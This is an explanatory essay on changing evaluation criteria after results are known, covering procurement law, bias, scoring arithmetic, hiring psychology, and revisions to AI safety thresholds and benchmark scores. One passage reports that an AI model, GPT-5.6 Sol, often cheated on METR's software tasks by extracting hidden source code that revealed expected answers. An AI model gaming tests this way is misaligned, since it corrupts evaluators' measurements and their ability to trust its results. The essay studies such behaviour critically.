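# Changing evaluation criteria after the results are known: legitimacy and perceived bias in public procurement, organisations and AI safety thresholds

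## What does it mean to revise criteria after the results are known?

Public bodies, examiners and employers usually decide how they will judge bids or people before seeing them, but sometimes they change the criteria afterwards. In an invented example, a council wants a new payroll system and announces that the contract will go to the cheapest bid that scores at least 70 out of 100 for quality. The firm that already runs the council's payroll, which most of the evaluation panel would like to keep, scores 68. The panel lowers the pass mark to 65. The firm now wins because its bid is the cheapest, and a more expensive rival that scored 74 loses.

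The panel may have had a good reason for the change. Perhaps someone copied the figure of 70 from a much larger contract and nobody checked it. But once the rival learns the order of events, it has good reason to suspect bias. Whether the change was biased and whether people had grounds to think so are separate questions, and evidence that settles one often doesn't settle the other. Both questions come up in public procurement (the buying of goods and services by public bodies), in exams and recruitment, and lately at AI companies that write safety rules for their own products.

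### What the panel changed

A criterion is a quality on which the evaluator judges candidates, bids or systems. The council might judge bids on reliability, user support and experience. A weighting is the share of the total score that a criterion carries, such as 50% for reliability, 30% for user support and 20% for experience. The scoring method is the rule that turns evidence into a score, including what counts as success. For reliability, the panel might take off marks for every outage in the past year. A threshold is the score or finding that triggers a consequence, such as a pass or a disqualification.

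The United Kingdom's *Procurement Act 2023* uses slightly different categories: award criteria, their relative importance, and an "assessment methodology", which includes both the scoring method and any rule that failure on a criterion disqualifies a bid. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders* allows relative importance to be expressed as a percentage or a ranking.

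The payroll panel changed the threshold and left everything else alone. It could have reached the same result by other routes. Suppose the firm scored 60 for reliability, 80 for support and 70 for experience:

0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 68

A late revision is a change to a criterion, weighting, threshold or scoring method that the evaluator makes after seeing some of the results. If the evaluator moved ten percentage points of weighting from reliability to support, the firm's total would become 24 + 32 + 14 = 70, a pass. The total would also be 70 if planned maintenance no longer counted as an outage, which would raise the reliability score to 64, or if experience were replaced with a new criterion on which the firm scored 80. A lower pass mark is probably the easiest late revision for an outsider to spot, whereas a new way of counting outages could look like a routine administrative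 change.

### When the change comes

How suspicious a change looks depends heavily on what the evaluator knew when making it, and on whether the bidders could still respond.

| Moment of the change | What the evaluator knows | What bidders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | The need, the market, perhaps which firms are likely to bid | Write their bids to whatever rules appear |
| After publication | Also which firms have asked questions or shown interest | Rewrite their bids, if the evaluator republishes the rules and leaves time |
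| After submissions close | Who has bid, but not what the bids contain | Nothing |
| After a first look at the results | Roughly which bids are strong, and on which criteria | Nothing, and they rarely know what the evaluator has seen |
| After scoring | Every score, and so exactly which change would alter the result | Nothing |
| After the decision | The winner, and who is complaining | Challenge the decision |

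The events in the Court of Justice of the European Union case *European Commission v Ireland* (2010) cover most of this timeline. On 16 May 2006 the Irish justice department advertised a contract for interpreting and translation in asylum matters, listing seven criteria without weightings. Twelve companies had bid by the deadline on 9 June. That day the members of the evaluation committee received suggested weightings to use when first reviewing the bids individually. Four days later one member, who had already examined some of the bids, emailed to propose different weightings. The committee first met on 22 June. It cut the weighting for qualifications and experience from 30% to 25%, raised the weighting for the suitability of the proposed arrangements from 10% to 15%, and then evaluated the bids together.

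The Court accepted the weightings of 9 June, although no bidder had seen them. The rules for this type of service did not require an authority to announce weightings in advance, and nothing showed that anyone had fixed them after opening the envelopes. But the Court found that changing the weightings on 22 June broke the duty of equal treatment. Ireland argued that the change was minor and that the same company would have won under the old weightings. The Court did not need to decide whether that was so, because it was enough that an effect on one of the bidders could not be ruled out at the time of the change.

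That reasoning explains why the dividing line is the moment the evaluator first reads the bids. An evaluator who shifts five points of weighting while the bids are sealed can only guess whom the change will help. The guess may be a good one if an incumbent is bidding, so earlier changes are safer but not entirely safe. Once the evaluator has read the bids, they know whom a change would help, and an honest change leaves the same record as a dishonest one. The Irish committee member may simply have learned from the bids, as evaluators do, that practical arrangements mattered more than the sheet allowed. The Court did not accuse anyone of favouritism, and the dates alone could not have shown whether there was any.

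The line is less sharp in a procedure with several rounds. Under the 2023 Act, an authority may run a competitive flexible procedure, in which it talks to suppliers or reviews their prototypes before asking for final bids. According to the Welsh Government's guidance, the authority may refine its criteria based on what it learns, provided it said at the outset that it might and finishes before inviting final tenders. For instance, it could publish a weighting as a range of 10% to 30% and move within that range. The evaluator has already seen a good deal by then, but the bidders get the revised documents and can still write their final bids to them. The relevant cutoff is when the evaluator first sees the material that will decide the award.

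The guidance also rules out any refinement that would have allowed a supplier who has already dropped out to stay in. According to the guidance, the Act is also unlikely to permit turning a "fail" into a "pass". The payroll panel did this after final bids, so both the change and its timing would conflict with the guidance.

### Changing, interpreting, waiving, correcting

People defending a late change to the criteria often call it something else, usually a clarification or a correction. Sometimes that description is accurate, and it matters whether it is.

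A changed rule applies to everyone. When the panel lowers the pass mark to 65, another bidder that scored 66 passes along with the favoured firm.

Interpreting a vague rule means settling a question that its words left open. A council that asks for "relevant experience", for example, must decide whether running payroll for a hospital counts. The Irish judgment allows authorities to interpret their criteria but requires them to keep the same interpretation throughout a procedure, for every bid. Interpretation is the act most easily confused with changing a criterion. If the panel decides what "relevant" means only after seeing that its favourite has worked for hospitals and the rival has not, the wording stays the same, but the effect may be the same as adding a new criterion.

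Waiving a rule excuses one candidate from it but leaves it in force for the others. If the panel had kept the pass mark at 70 and let the incumbent through at 68, the stranger on 66 would still be out. Some waivers are lawful. Under the 2023 Act, an authority *may* disregard a bid that is late or over the word limit, so it can also choose to read it. It becomes a problem when the authority excuses one late bid and disregards another.

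Correcting a scoring error changes the result but not the rule. If a clerk added the marks wrongly and the firm's true score was 71, the firm had always met the pass mark of 70. A misprint in the rule itself is harder to classify. Suppose the notice gave the pass mark as 70 when the council had approved 65. Correcting it would restore what the council meant, but it would change the rule for bidders, who relied on the printed figure. A minute recording the approved figure, dated before the bids came in, would at least show that the panel did not invent the mistake after seeing the scores.

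### Bias, apparent bias and a decision already made

Actual bias is a partiality or prejudice in the decision-maker's mind that the evidence could not shift. Apparent bias exists when the circumstances would lead a fair and informed observer to see a real possibility of bias, whether or not there was any. The English version of this test comes from the House of Lords case *Porter v Magill*, and Cooper (2007) quotes it in *When not to sit*. Proving actual bias takes clear and direct evidence, which, as Groves (2009) points out in *The Rule Against Bias*, is hard to get unless the decision-maker admits it or has said something damning in public. A claim of apparent bias needs much less evidence, and a court can uphold it without finding that anyone was in fact partial.

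Since either actual or apparent bias can overturn a decision, a litigant who suspects actual bias has good reason to plead apparent bias instead. Groves quotes an Australian judge, Ian Callinan, who conceded that apparent bias may in exceptional cases be "a polite fiction" for actual bias that nobody can prove. A ruling of apparent bias against the payroll panel would therefore leave open whether its members were actually biased.

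A predetermined outcome is one that someone chose before the evaluation and then used the evaluation to justify. Having a preference does not by itself make an outcome predetermined. Landmark Chambers' *Bias and predetermination in planning law* (2020), a set of slides by a group of London barristers, summarises *Lewis v Redcar*, a dispute over a council's planning decision that had become a party political issue in an election campaign. The High Court thought an informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The Court of Appeal held that councillors may hold and voice opinions on planning matters, and that a challenger must show something more, the appearance of "a predetermined, closed mind". Its judges relied on councillors' accountability to voters, so a procurement panel, which is not elected, may be given less leeway.

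If the payroll panel had agreed in a message before the tender that the incumbent would get the contract whatever the bids looked like, that would be strong evidence that the contest was a sham. Wanting to keep the incumbent would not be enough by itself. Predetermination does not require late changes to the criteria, since a panel set on one firm can write them to suit that firm from the start. An evaluator who starts with an open mind can also become biased partway through reading the bids.

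Legitimacy also has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept, which it traces to the sociologist Max Weber, about what people believe about an authority from a normative one about whether the authority's power is justified. The entry is mostly about states, but the distinction also applies to smaller bodies. Normative legitimacy is the decision-maker's right to have the decision accepted, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision-maker has that right. If the council never reveals that it lowered the pass mark, the rival may accept its defeat without complaint, and the award will seem legitimate without being so. A council that honestly corrects a real mistake on the record may have the right to have its decision accepted and still not be believed.

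Neither sense depends only on who wins. Procedural fairness is how fairly an evaluator reaches a decision, as distinct from whether the outcome is fair. The incumbent may well be the best choice for the council and still have won through an unfair procedure.

### When the fixed rule is wrong

A rule fixed in advance limits manipulation because nobody can tailor it to a bid that does not yet exist. It also commits the evaluator to any mistake it contains. The pass mark of 70 may have come from a larger contract, say for a hospital network that needed far more reliability than a council does. If so, and the panel keeps to 70, residents pay for a more expensive rival whose extra quality they don't need, and a firm that could have done the job loses because of somebody else's copying error. If the panel lowers the mark, the rival that spent money on reaching 74 loses under terms nobody told it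 about. Lowering the mark is also unfair to firms that saw the 70 and didn't bid, and they are the easiest to overlook because they don't appear in the file. The council could cancel and start again, which treats everyone alike, but that takes months and the old payroll contract may run out first.

How strictly the panel should keep to the rule depends partly on how bad the mistake is and partly on how the panel learned of it. The hospital document would have shown that the pass mark of 70 was wrong whichever firm had scored 68. A favoured bidder's failure is much weaker evidence of a mistake, though it may prompt someone to look for the document.

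AI developers face this choice over rules they set for themselves. A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, for example in cyber attack or weapons design, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards to an AI model. The developer sets out these thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them, in a document called a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in its December 2025 update. All twelve frameworks include provisions for revising them.

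The first look at an AI model's results comes with the first test, and the company that sees them has usually built the model and written the threshold itself. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model named Astra had come near the "Critical" threshold for cyber attack. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold: given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unreported flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI was therefore rewriting its rules after a first look at the results, though the dates do not show whether it was loosening or tightening them.

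## How far can a late change in scoring move the result?

How much a late revision can do depends on how close the scores are and on how the bids differ. Suppose a council scores two bids out of 100 for quality and for price. Bid A gets 80 for quality and 60 for price, and bid B gets 65 and 80. If quality carries a weighting of w and price carries the rest, the totals are:

A = 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w

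B = 65w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 15w

The bids tie when quality carries about 57.1% of the weight (35w = 20, where w is the quality weight). At 60%, A wins by 72 to 71. At 55%, B wins by 71.75 to 71. A council could defend either weighting in good faith, but someone who has seen the four scores can choose the one that makes their preferred bid win.

Each percentage point of weighting moved from quality to price shifts the gap between A and B by 0.35 marks. A move of five points, the size of the changes in the Irish translation contract, can therefore overturn a lead of up to 1.75 marks. The effect is larger when the bids differ more. If one bid scores 90 for quality and 40 for price and the other scores the reverse, the same move shifts the gap by five marks. If one bid is better on both criteria, it beats the other under any weighting.

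A compromise bid may also lose at every weighting. A bid C with 72 for quality and 68 for price totals 68 + 4w. At least one of A and B scores higher at every weighting, although neither beats C on both criteria. A panel that wanted C to win would have to change something other than the weights, perhaps by adding a criterion on which C does well.

### Pass marks and measurement error

The payroll firm scored 68 against a pass mark of 70, but another panel might have given it 66 or 71. If the scores that different panels would give the same bid follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 marks, a bid that averages 68 has about a 25% chance of reaching 70 with any one panel. Lowering the pass mark to 65 raises its chance of passing to about 84%.

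Measurement error also gives an honest panel a reason to lower the pass mark, since a 68 is hard to tell apart from a 70. But if the panel lowers the mark to 65, a firm that scored 63 can make the same argument, and the same argument would apply to any lower mark. A firm that scored 71 may also have passed by luck, but nobody proposes to fail it.

Rescoring can be lopsided in the same way. Say the council has only the failed bids independently scored a second time, and counts the better result. The firm's chance of passing rises from 25% to 44%, even though the pass mark stays the same. A firm that averages 72 had a 25% chance of failing the first scoring, but if it passed, its bid isn't scored again.

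### Price scores that depend on the other bids

A common formula gives the cheapest bid 100 marks for price and every other bid 100 × (lowest price ÷ its own price). In this example, quality and price each count for half of the total score.

| Bid | Price | Quality score | Total with F in the contest | Total after F withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | £100,000 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| E | £80,000 | 65 | 63.75 | 82.5 |
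| F | £50,000 | 25 | 62.5 | – |

The contract moves from D to E if F withdraws, even though F ranks last. While F is competing, its low price sets the scale for price marks, so D gets 50 and E gets 62.5, a gap of 12.5. After F withdraws, E's price sets the scale and the gap grows to 20 marks, enough to outweigh D's better quality.

Nobody has changed the scoring here. But if the authority has already seen the scores when it decides whether to disqualify F for a price that looks too low to be credible, it is also choosing between D and E. Scoring each price against a fixed sum, such as a published budget, removes the problem.

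### Several rubrics to choose from

An evaluator may also have a choice of whole rubrics, each with its own criteria, weightings and pass mark. Suppose a candidate isn't good enough, and each of ten rubrics has a 5% chance of wrongly passing them. If the rubrics err independently, the chance that at least one of them passes the candidate is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

In practice rubrics overlap because they draw on the same interviews or documents, so a candidate who fails one will probably fail similar ones. If the ten rubrics formed five pairs, and the two in each pair always agreed, the chance would be 23%. If all ten always agreed, it would be 5%, and choosing among them would not help the evaluator.

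The arithmetic is standard in statistics, and the best-known warnings about how it affects honest people come from research methods. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing for "hypothesising after the results are known", in which a researcher forms a hypothesis from the data and then presents it as a prediction. The reader can't tell how many other hypotheses the researcher would have presented just as willingly.

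In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken went further, arguing that the problem arises even if the researcher runs only one analysis and isn't trying to get a particular result. If the data had come out differently, a different analysis would have seemed reasonable, so there were several ways to get a favourable result. An evaluator who changes one weighting, once, for a reason they sincerely believe, is in much the same position. If the favourite had done badly on experience rather than reliability, the evaluator might have doubted the experience weighting instead. This is why many researchers now preregister their analysis, putting the plan on record before they see the data.

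### What the direction of the changes reveals

An outsider usually can't see why an evaluator changed a rule but can often see whom the change helped. Suppose 10% of those who make late revisions are trying to help a preferred side, and their changes do help it 95% of the time. The changes of honest revisers help that side half the time, by chance. After one favourable change, the probability that the reviser was motivated is:

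(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.17

After three favourable changes in a row from the same reviser, the probability that the reviser is dishonest is 43%. That gives an observer good reason to be suspicious, though the reviser is still more likely to be honest.

I̶n̶put figures like these are guesses, and the 50% is probably the weakest of them.

Evaluators tend to check a rule when a result surprises them, and they are more surprised when a favourite fails than when another candidate does. So an honest evaluator may mostly find the mistakes that hurt the favourite. If 80% of honest changes help the preferred side, three changes in a row that help it raise the probability of deliberate favouritism only to 16%.

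The result also depends on the starting figure. A rival who starts out thinking that 30% of revisers are motivated ends up at 75% after the same three changes, which may be one reason the loser finds the same record convincing and the panel does not. The calculation treats the changes as independent, but three consequences of one corrected error should count as roughly one change. It also assumes that the observer has counted every change, including those nobody complained about.

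A recent case shows how hard it is to count late changes. OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it and put it back up the same afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. On a mathematics test, the score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then recovered to 83%. Astra's coding score rose by 0.2 points, and its score on a set of puzzle games was higher than in the draft sent to journalists. But on a healthcare test, OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models.

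If these count as four changes in Astra's favour and one against, the formula gives a 13% probability of motive, barely above the initial 10%, because the single unfavourable change cuts the odds by a factor of ten. If motivated revisers helped their own side only 80% of the time, the probability would be 23%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the edits ran mostly one way, which is a fair count but weak evidence of motive.

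Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from web archives. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what they had changed.

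### One AI model, several scores

Some testers of AI models have published how each scoring choice would have changed the result. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

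METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released earlier in the year, while the highest would have put it far ahead.

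METR calculated these figures after seeing the attempts. But it already had a standard method, and it published all three results and said that none was robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR said that it had not changed its conclusions in response to that review.

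Scoring choices that few readers would notice can also change the result. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted a curve to models' success rates had cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. In the same post, other reasonable curves gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

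The author also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its results but lowered its estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. The author tried these alternatives after seeing all the results, but published them, and most lowered METR's own recent 50% figures.

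The software around a model can move its score even further. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, connects each model to the games through a harness, a program that controls what the model can see and remember. At the launch in March 2026, the official leaderboard excluded custom-built harnesses because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'.

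GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company examined some of the games after seeing that score and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and OpenAI published both figures.

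OpenAI clearly stood to gain from the change and had already seen the result. It also had a reason for the change that didn't depend on the result, since it uses both settings in its own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all customers and were not developed for the test. He conceded that letting each company use different settings made comparisons less equal.

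That inequality was already affecting the ranking. Sol scored 38.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but the Opus score came from the official harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia.

In September ARC Prize itself tested Astra on two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's memory features. With the memory features on and reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%. ARC Prize didn't state whether it chose the second harness before or after seeing Astra's first results. But it published scores for all six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses and promised to report scores from both from then on.

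Because both sets of scores were public, outsiders could catch misleading comparisons. Several news outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize's table may also explain one of the changes Forlini found. OpenAI's draft gave Astra 98.6%, its score at maximum effort, while the live post gave 99.99%, close to its 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI's stated policy was to report the best score at any effort level. This amounts to choosing the most favourable of several rubrics, though the post disclosed the policy.

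### Correcting the test itself

Scoring sometimes changes because the answer key was wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow a human review. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores were higher but the ranking of models was similar.

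A correction like this can change a score substantially. Of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. A model that had solved 35% of the old set could reach about 69% on the new one if it had failed all 19 of those problems and then solved the 12 corrected ones. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from 35% to 72.5%. That is slightly more than the correction alone could produce, so if the figures are right, some of the rise must have come from differences between test runs.

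Epoch had seen many models' scores before it corrected the problems. OpenAI, one of the companies it was testing, had also funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. In its favour, Epoch announced the review before it had the new scores, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the number of changes in each tier and links to the old version. The similar ranking also makes favouritism less likely, though a fair correction could also change the order.

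OpenAI's two audits of coding tests gave outsiders less to check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI itself selected in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI judged 59.4% of them flawed, mostly because the automated checks rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test, on which the best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs that the training data of every leading model it examined included some of the problems or solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

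Auditing only the tasks that a model fails is like rescoring only the bids that failed. It finds errors that lower scores but mostly misses checks that accept wrong solutions, because the model appeared to solve those tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second, broader audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro for closer review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and this time the flaws could either lower or raise scores. Human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had checks that could let incomplete solutions pass.

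When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, leading models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so it was hardly escaping a test that made its models look bad. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. But OpenAI published no scores for the tasks it considered sound in either audit, so readers could not see whether removing the flawed ones would have changed the models' ranking.

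## Do evaluators bend criteria towards the candidate they prefer?

A panel that has seen the scores can often find a defensible weighting that makes its favourite win. It is hard to tell from real contracts how often panels do this, because no two bids are alike and few panels write down their preferences. Psychologists have therefore used invented applications for jobs and college places. They can put a man's name on some copies of a file and a woman's on others. If the two groups of readers then value the same qualification differently, the name is probably the reason.

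### Where the standard moves

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked 73 students to assess an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. The students rated the applicant's qualities and how much each quality mattered for the job.

The students rated the man and the woman as equally streetwise and equally educated, so they did not favour the man by exaggerating his schooling. But they did change their ratings of what the job required. They gave education an average importance of 8.27 when the male applicant was educated and 7.07 when he wasn't. They did not raise its importance when the female applicant was educated.

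A shift of 1.2 points can decide a close contest. Suppose a panel turns these importance ratings into weightings, and street experience is rated 7.5 in both cases (an invented figure). Education's share of the total weighting then rises from 48.5% to 52.4%. If one candidate scores 90 for education and 40 for street experience, and a rival scores the reverse, the gap between them moves by about four marks.

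In a second experiment, 112 students judged an applicant for a post as professor of women's studies. This time participants, mainly the women, favoured the female applicant and gave more importance to whichever qualifications she had. So the standard seems to have shifted to suit the candidate the evaluator preferred, whether a man or a woman.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports the same habit when people chose between two candidates. It covers six studies on hiring and college admissions, some about gender and some about race. In one, men chose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other more experience, and the researchers varied which candidate had which. The participants tended to pick the man and to name whatever he had more of as the deciding factor. Norton and colleagues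 also found that people inflated the value of a candidate's qualifications to favour someone from a group other than their own.

Bending criteria is most likely to matter when candidates' records are mixed, as Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) showed in *Processes in Racial Discrimination*. White students assessed Black and white college applicants whose records were strong throughout, weak throughout or mixed. The more prejudiced students treated the two groups alike when the records were uniformly strong or weak. When the records were mixed, they favoured the white applicants and weighed the conflicting credentials in a way that justified doing so. This fits the way weightings work, since they make a difference only when neither candidate is better on everything.

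Evaluators can also hide a preference when a candidate's record is mixed. In a hiring experiment reported in *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination* (Barron, Ditlmann, Gehrig and colleagues, 2025), some participants discriminated against women openly, while others did so only when their choice would not reveal their motive.

These results suggest how the payroll panel could be biased without recording anything false. The panel accepts that the incumbent scored 60 for reliability. But because it hoped the incumbent would win, it asks whether reliability deserves half the marks, which it would not have asked if the incumbent had scored 80. Almost any weighting has respectable arguments in its favour, so the panel finds one for a lower weighting and applies the new weighting correctly to every bid. Anyone who checks the file, including the panel members, will find no errors.

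### Feeling objective

Uhlmann and Cohen also asked participants how objective they thought they had been, and those who thought themselves most objective showed the most bias. Shifting the criteria may have made them feel objective by giving them a justification for their choice. But the feeling may come first and lead to bias, by persuading people that whatever occurs to them must be sound. In the two researchers' 2007 follow-up, *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"*, participants who were first led to think of themselves as objective relied more on their sexist beliefs when judging applicants.

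*Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (Lindner, Graser and Nosek, 2014) complicates that account. The researchers prompted some participants to think of themselves as objective and others as biased before they judged a younger or older applicant. Both prompts increased discrimination against the older applicant. If this is right, thinking about one's own fairness may increase discrimination whatever one concludes, so reminding a panel that it might be biased is not an obvious remedy.

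### A larger retest

The 73 students were split across four versions of a file, with about 18 per version. Groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two versions only if the gap is nearly a full standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of study. The claim about shifting criteria is harder still to test because it compares two gaps, how much more education matters when the man has it and how much more it matters when the woman has it. The difference between those gaps would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

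The results were also inconsistent. Uhlmann and Cohen combined the importance ratings into two indices, and the effect they predicted was statistically significant on only one. Some of the preferences appeared mainly among men or mainly among women. With two indices and two sexes to examine, an effect that appears in only one part of the data is more likely to be due to chance than one that appears throughout. The result could still be right, but it needed to be replicated.

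Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated the 2005 police chief study with a much larger sample and a preregistered analysis plan. Uhlmann was on the team, so the retest was not fully independent, though he had little to gain from seeing his own findings fail. The team combined the original materials with those from the 2007 follow-up and set out beforehand what four rival theories predicted.

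None of the original effects replicated, and several reversed. Male evaluators favoured the female applicants by 0.13 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen female applicant would outscore a randomly chosen male one about 54% of the time. Female evaluators had no consistent preference. Overall, the applicant's sex did not change how evaluators rated the applicants' qualities or which criteria they thought important.

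Hardly anyone expected this. The team asked 194 researchers to forecast the results, and 184 of them predicted that male evaluators would favour men.

One explanation that Tierney and colleagues tested is that participants have learned to recognise such experiments, and rate a woman applying to be police chief more highly to avoid looking sexist. People who had taken part in similar studies were more favourable to women, which supports this explanation. But so were people who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, which suggests that some of the favour was sincere. The team leaned towards the first explanation because it was men who favoured women, and men are more likely to say they fear appearing sexist.

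Wariness of experiments is probably only part of the explanation. *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (Schaerer, du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) pooled 85 field audits, in which researchers sent employers matched applications from invented men and women, covering more than 360,000 applications between 1976 and 2020. The employers did not know they were in a study, yet their preference for men in traditionally male jobs disappeared over the period and, if anything, slightly reversed after about 2009. The students of 2005 may have had a preference that evaluators in 2020 mostly lacked.

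If evaluators no longer prefer the man, they have no reason to bend the criteria towards him. Finding no bending would then be only weak evidence against constructed criteria, because evaluators might still bend the criteria for a candidate they did prefer. But the male evaluators in the retest did prefer women, and the criteria still did not shift overall. Their preference was small, so any shift it caused may have been too small to detect. The result is still evidence against the idea that people routinely rewrite the standard to suit their choice.

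Only participants who rated themselves as highly objective constructed criteria that favoured the female applicants. Prompting a sense of objectivity also made male evaluators rate the women more favourably, the reverse of what Uhlmann and Cohen had found. Feeling objective may strengthen whatever leaning a person already has. This explanation was not devised purely after the results, since one of the four theories, which attributed the favour to evaluators' political convictions, had predicted both of them. But it fits opposite outcomes in 2005 and 2020, so it needs a test in which researchers measure evaluators' leanings first.

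People who felt objective were no less biased in either the original experiments or the retest. So if a member of the payroll panel sincerely insists that the incumbent's score did not affect the new pass mark, the rival learns that the member believes this, but little about whether it is true.

### Rating the criteria first

The third of the 2005 experiments bears most directly on late revisions. Uhlmann and Cohen had half of 117 adults rate the importance of the criteria before reading about the applicant for police chief. The others rated the criteria afterwards, as in the first experiment. Those who rated the criteria afterwards favoured the man, but the discrimination disappeared among those who had committed to their ratings first.

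This result strengthens the case that shifting criteria cause the bias, because fixing the criteria first changed the choice as well as the explanation. If the students in the first experiment had settled on the man for some other reason and adjusted the criteria only to justify their choice, fixing the criteria first would have changed only the explanation. But rating the criteria first may have made people more careful throughout the task, and the experiment can't rule that out.

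The sample is too small to show that the gap "disappeared". Each group had about 29 members if the experiment divided people only by the applicant's sex and by when they rated the criteria, and fewer if it divided them further. Even if the committed participants had given the man and the woman identical average ratings, the data would still have been compatible with a real gap of half a standard deviation in either direction.

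The 2020 retest did not check this finding, because it drew on the first of the 2005 experiments, not the third. Tierney and colleagues describe the nearest thing to a repeat, a large 2019 experiment by their co-author Charles Ebersole on a different subject. Participants read about two studies with opposite results on whether home care or day care is better for children. One study had assigned children to each kind of care at random, and the other had matched similar children statistically. Participants who learned the results straight away tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their existing beliefs, but those who first had to say which method was more valid did not.

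Ebersole had registered that prediction before running the experiment. Committing to a standard first has now reduced or removed a bias in two experiments, fourteen years apart and on unrelated questions. This is decent support for the general idea, but the evidence about hiring itself still comes mainly from 117 people.

The child care experiment also tested whether people favour the method that gives the answer they hope for or the one that gives the answer they expect. Some participants used day care, or planned to, but believed that home care was better. They hoped to learn that day care was just as good but expected to learn that it wasn't. In Ebersole's data, these participants preferred the method that gave the answer they expected, whereas Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) had found the opposite in an earlier, smaller experiment. Tierney and colleagues wrote the plan for this analysis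 after Ebersole had collected the data, so its result deserves a little less confidence than the finding about commitment.

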